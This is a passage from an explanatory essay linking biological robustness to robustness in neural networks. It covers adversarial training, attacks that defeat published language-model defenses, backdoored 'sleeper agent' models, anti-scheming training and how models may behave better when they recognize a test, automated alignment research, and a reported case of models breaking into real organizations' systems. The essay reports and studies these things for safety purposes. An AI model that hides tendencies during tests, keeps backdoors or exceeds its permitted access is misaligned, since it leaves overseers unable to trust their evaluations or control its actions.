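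The best evidence from living cells comes from yeast. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, used data from earlier experiments on 4,656 strains that each lacked one gene. He compared the number of environments in which each strain grew poorly with the number of second mutations that killed or weakened it, and found a rank correlation of 0.39. Two separate datasets on growth in different environments also had a correlation of only 0.39, so measurement noise probably hides part of the relationship. The same genes thus tend to protect yeast against both environmental change and mutation. This fits the by-product explanation, though deleting genes cannot show which kind of protection selection originally favored.

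Siegal and Bergman found that robustness to mutation can evolve even when selection favors no particular trait. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of 10 genes governed by a formula also used in recurrent neural networks. Each population started as copies of one random network, and for 400 generations mutations replaced individual gene interactions with new random values. The simulation discarded individuals whose gene activities never settled into a steady state, but in some runs it accepted any steady state equally. In those runs the gene activities drifted, yet the networks quickly became less sensitive to mutation. Discarding individuals that never settled is still a form of selection, and it was enough to produce robustness because networks that settle quickly also tend to be less sensitive to mutation. More densely connected networks evolved more robustness.

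The rules by which genes switch each other on and off may also provide robustness. Kadelka (2025), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, reviews models in which every gene is either on or off. Nearly all the rules in expert-built models are "canalizing", which here means that at least one input has a value that fixes the result whatever the other inputs do. For example, if a gene turns on when gene 1 is on or when genes 2 and 3 are both on, switching one randomly chosen input changes the result in 5 cases out of 12. If the gene instead turns on when an odd number of inputs are on, switching any input changes the result. The paper suggests that ordinary biochemistry, such as molecules that act only above a threshold, may produce canalizing rules without selection for robustness. Similarly, in a neural network, the output of a unit that replaces every negative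 number with zero stays at zero after small changes in its inputs whenever their sum is well below zero.

Selection may still act directly on genetic robustness in some cases. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* reports gene activity measurements that the by-product explanation alone does not account for. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes experiments in which bacteria that had accumulated many mutations contained more of two proteins that help other proteins fold. Overproducing one of these proteins improved the fitness of the mutants but not of their ancestors. In the simulations in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz, 2023), selection favored high robustness to mutation in constant environments and lower robustness after a change.

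For a network in use, robustness to mutation matters much less than robustness to the environment, because its weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, while its inputs vary all the time. The designer can therefore aim directly for robustness to varied inputs.

### Adversarial training

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard form of the method, called adversarial training. Instead of the average loss on the training examples, it lowers the average of the worst loss that a permitted change to each example can cause:

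minimize over w: average of [ max over δ in S of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y its correct label, w the weights and δ a change to the photograph. S is the set of permitted changes, and the designer chooses it. A common choice is to let every pixel change by at most a small amount ε:

S = { δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

For small color photographs, Madry and colleagues allowed brightness changes of up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. The objective covers every combination of these changes, but no change outside S, such as a rotation of the photograph or a large change in color.

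One training step for the apple sorter would go as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of photographs and adds a random change from S to each.
2. Keeping the weights fixed, it calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel.
3. It moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds ε.
4. It repeats the second and third steps several times.
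5. It updates the weights by gradient descent on the altered photographs, with their original labels.

The third step has the formula

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w; x + δ, y)))

where "clip" limits each entry of δ to between −ε and ε. With seven repetitions, the computer calculates eight gradients for every update instead of one. The search usually finds a harmful change, but it need not find the worst one.

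Evolution has no exact counterpart to this search. Nothing selects mutations or bad weather for the harm they do. Parasites come closest, since selection favors those that exploit their hosts' weaknesses, but that selection acts on a separate population over many generations.

In the two-weight model, the outcome of adversarial training depends heavily on S. Suppose again that x₁ is always +1 or −1, that x₂ equals x₁ in every training example, and that the correct answer is x₁. Ordinary training determines only the sum w₁ + w₂. Adversarial training adds a worst-case error that depends on the weights and on S. Long training with ε below 1 gives the following results.

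| Permitted changes | Extra worst-case error | Final weights | Error when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input by up to ε | ε(\|w₁\| + \|w₂\|) | Any pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | Between −1 and 0, depending on the run |
| Both inputs, by a combined distance of up to ε | ε√(w₁² + w₂²) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 in every run |
| Only x₂, by up to ε | ε\|w₂\| | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The first set of changes corrects a network with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, whose worst-case error is twice that of the competing networks, but differences among weights between 0 and 1 still depend on the random seed. The second set makes the runs converge on the same wrong answer, as weight decay does. Only the third set produces the right network, because it includes changes that separate the relevant input from the irrelevant one. A company that trained its apple sorter on tiny pixel changes might therefore see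 no improvement under yellow lamps.

### Changes outside the trained set

In experiments by Madry and colleagues, an image classifier with ordinary training had an accuracy of 95.2% on unaltered photographs and 3.5% on photographs with the worst changes their search could find. Adversarial training made the network much more robust to changes in S, raising its accuracy on the altered photographs to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on the unaltered ones to 87.3%.

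Later researchers tested such networks on other changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against one kind of change did not guarantee robustness to others and sometimes made a network more vulnerable to them. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to some kinds of change must reduce robustness to others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found a similar pattern for ordinary damage to images, with adversarial training improving robustness to random noise and blur but reducing it for fog and altered contrast. They proposed that a network trained against pixel noise learns to ignore fine detail, which noise and blur affect, and relies on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog alters.

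*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 706 adversarially trained image models under 23 shifts in the images and six kinds of change absent from training. Robustness fell sharply under these shifts. Models that were more robust in familiar conditions also tended to be more robust in unfamiliar ones, but the researchers predicted from this trend that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robustness under shift.

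Training on more varied images seems to improve robustness. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model adversarially from the start on images and captions from the web, instead of adding a short adversarial stage at the end. They report that it was about 20% more robust than the best earlier models on a standard image collection for which it had no specific training. This is evidence of robustness on new images and tasks, but weaker evidence of robustness to new kinds of change.

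Language models pose a harder problem, because no simple formula describes the hostile requests they may receive. Developers usually train on examples that testers or programs have found, so S is in practice a growing list. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but more computation. Attackers who used more computing power also succeeded more often, even against adversarially trained models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, some of which relied on training. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

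These are worst cases found by people looking for failures, whereas ordinary changes of conditions are not chosen to expose a model's weak points. But the results show that a low failure rate on the attacks used in training or testing is poor evidence that a model will resist other attacks.

### Removing a tendency or hiding it

When training stops a model from behaving badly, it may have removed the tendency or only stopped it from showing in the trained conditions, as a biological buffer does with a harmful allele. A small made-up model shows how gradient descent can do some of each. Let t be the strength of an unwanted tendency. Suppose that all the training situations share some cue, such as the style in which people write tests, and that a weight g lets the cue suppress the behavior:

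behavior in training = t − ag
behavior elsewhere = t

The number a measures how strongly the cue registers in the network. At first t is 1 and g is 0. Training continues until the behavior in training is zero, which it can achieve by lowering t, raising g, or both. Gradient descent changes each in proportion to its influence on the behavior and ends with

t = a² / (1 + a²)

A tenth of the tendency remains outside training if a is 1/3, half if a is 1, and nine tenths if a is 3. The behavior in training is zero in all three cases, so tests that contain the cue cannot distinguish them.

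As with the rare examples in the two-weight model, even a small share of training examples without the cue would eventually bring t to zero. Weight decay would also slowly shrink t and g together, whereas mutation keeps adding new variation hidden by a biological buffer.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared, then applied standard safety training. The bad behavior persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training on prompts that provoked the behavior without the cue stopped it on those prompts, but the models became better at recognizing the real cue and still behaved badly when it appeared. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden tendency, but because the researchers installed the tendency on purpose, it does not show how often ordinary training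 creates one.

### Anti-scheming training

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on the most direct test of this question in a commercial model. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues published the results in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured covert actions, a broader category than scheming that includes secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test.

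The researchers used a method called deliberative alignment. They wrote a short set of principles against covert action and deception, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to recall and reason about these principles before acting. They then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 settings, chosen to be unlike the training situations.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
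|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The roughly thirtyfold reduction in unfamiliar settings suggests that the models had not just memorized the training cases. The training also mostly worked on models that the researchers had first given a misaligned goal, although further testing still found misbehavior.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and did so more often after the training. When the researchers edited the reasoning to remove the belief that the situation was a test, covert actions became more common, and when they strengthened that belief, covert actions became rarer. They could not rule out that the improvement came partly from the models recognizing tests.

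If o3 never acted covertly when it recognized a test, and training changed only how often it recognized one, it would have to go from recognizing no tests to recognizing 97% of them to bring its rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4%. If it recognized half of them after training, its rate in the other half would be 0.8%, still far below 13%. Test recognition could therefore account for the whole effect only if the model recognized nearly every test, and its written reasoning may not show how often it does. This rough calculation also assumes that tests the model does not recognize resemble real use.

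### Automated fixes for ten failures

In August 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows program published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in a language model, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, aiming to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

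The study measures success by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. Anthropic calls this the safety headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

According to Anthropic, automated researchers closed 85% of the headroom for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Closing 85% would mean, for example, that a model behaves honestly in 94% of test cases after the training, up from 60% before it. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and had to develop their methods in one shot, while the automated researchers improved theirs by repeated testing, so the comparison partly measures the value of repeated attempts. The automated researchers did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas.

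Repeated testing can also produce methods that work only on the benchmarks in use, just as a network can overfit its training data. The researchers therefore tried the best methods on tests not used in the search. The improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark, to Petri (a tool that simulates long conversations in which a tester tries to provoke bad behavior), and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. The larger models have entirely different weights, so the methods' success did not depend on accidents of one training run.

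Such training may remove the tendencies themselves. The fixes worked in several formats and on several models, and a fix that only suppressed answers to particular benchmark questions would probably have failed in long conversations. The anti-scheming results also support this interpretation, because the improvement extended to settings unlike those used in training.

On the other reading, a model that behaves better whenever a situation looks like a test would pass all these evaluations, because a held-out benchmark and a simulated conversation are still tests. In the small model, they would all correspond to inputs that contain the cue. The failures the study covers are also ones that researchers already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people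 nor AI systems notice, even if no system sabotages the work. It attributes this risk to tasks that have no clear measure of success and are hard to supervise. Deciding whether a benchmark captures what matters in real use is plausibly one of these tasks.

Anthropic's own incidents offer some evidence for each reading. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later reported that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its production models, and suggested that updated training environments were responsible. But it said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at these behaviors, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted limits. It says that finding the most worrying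 behaviors before release remains difficult.
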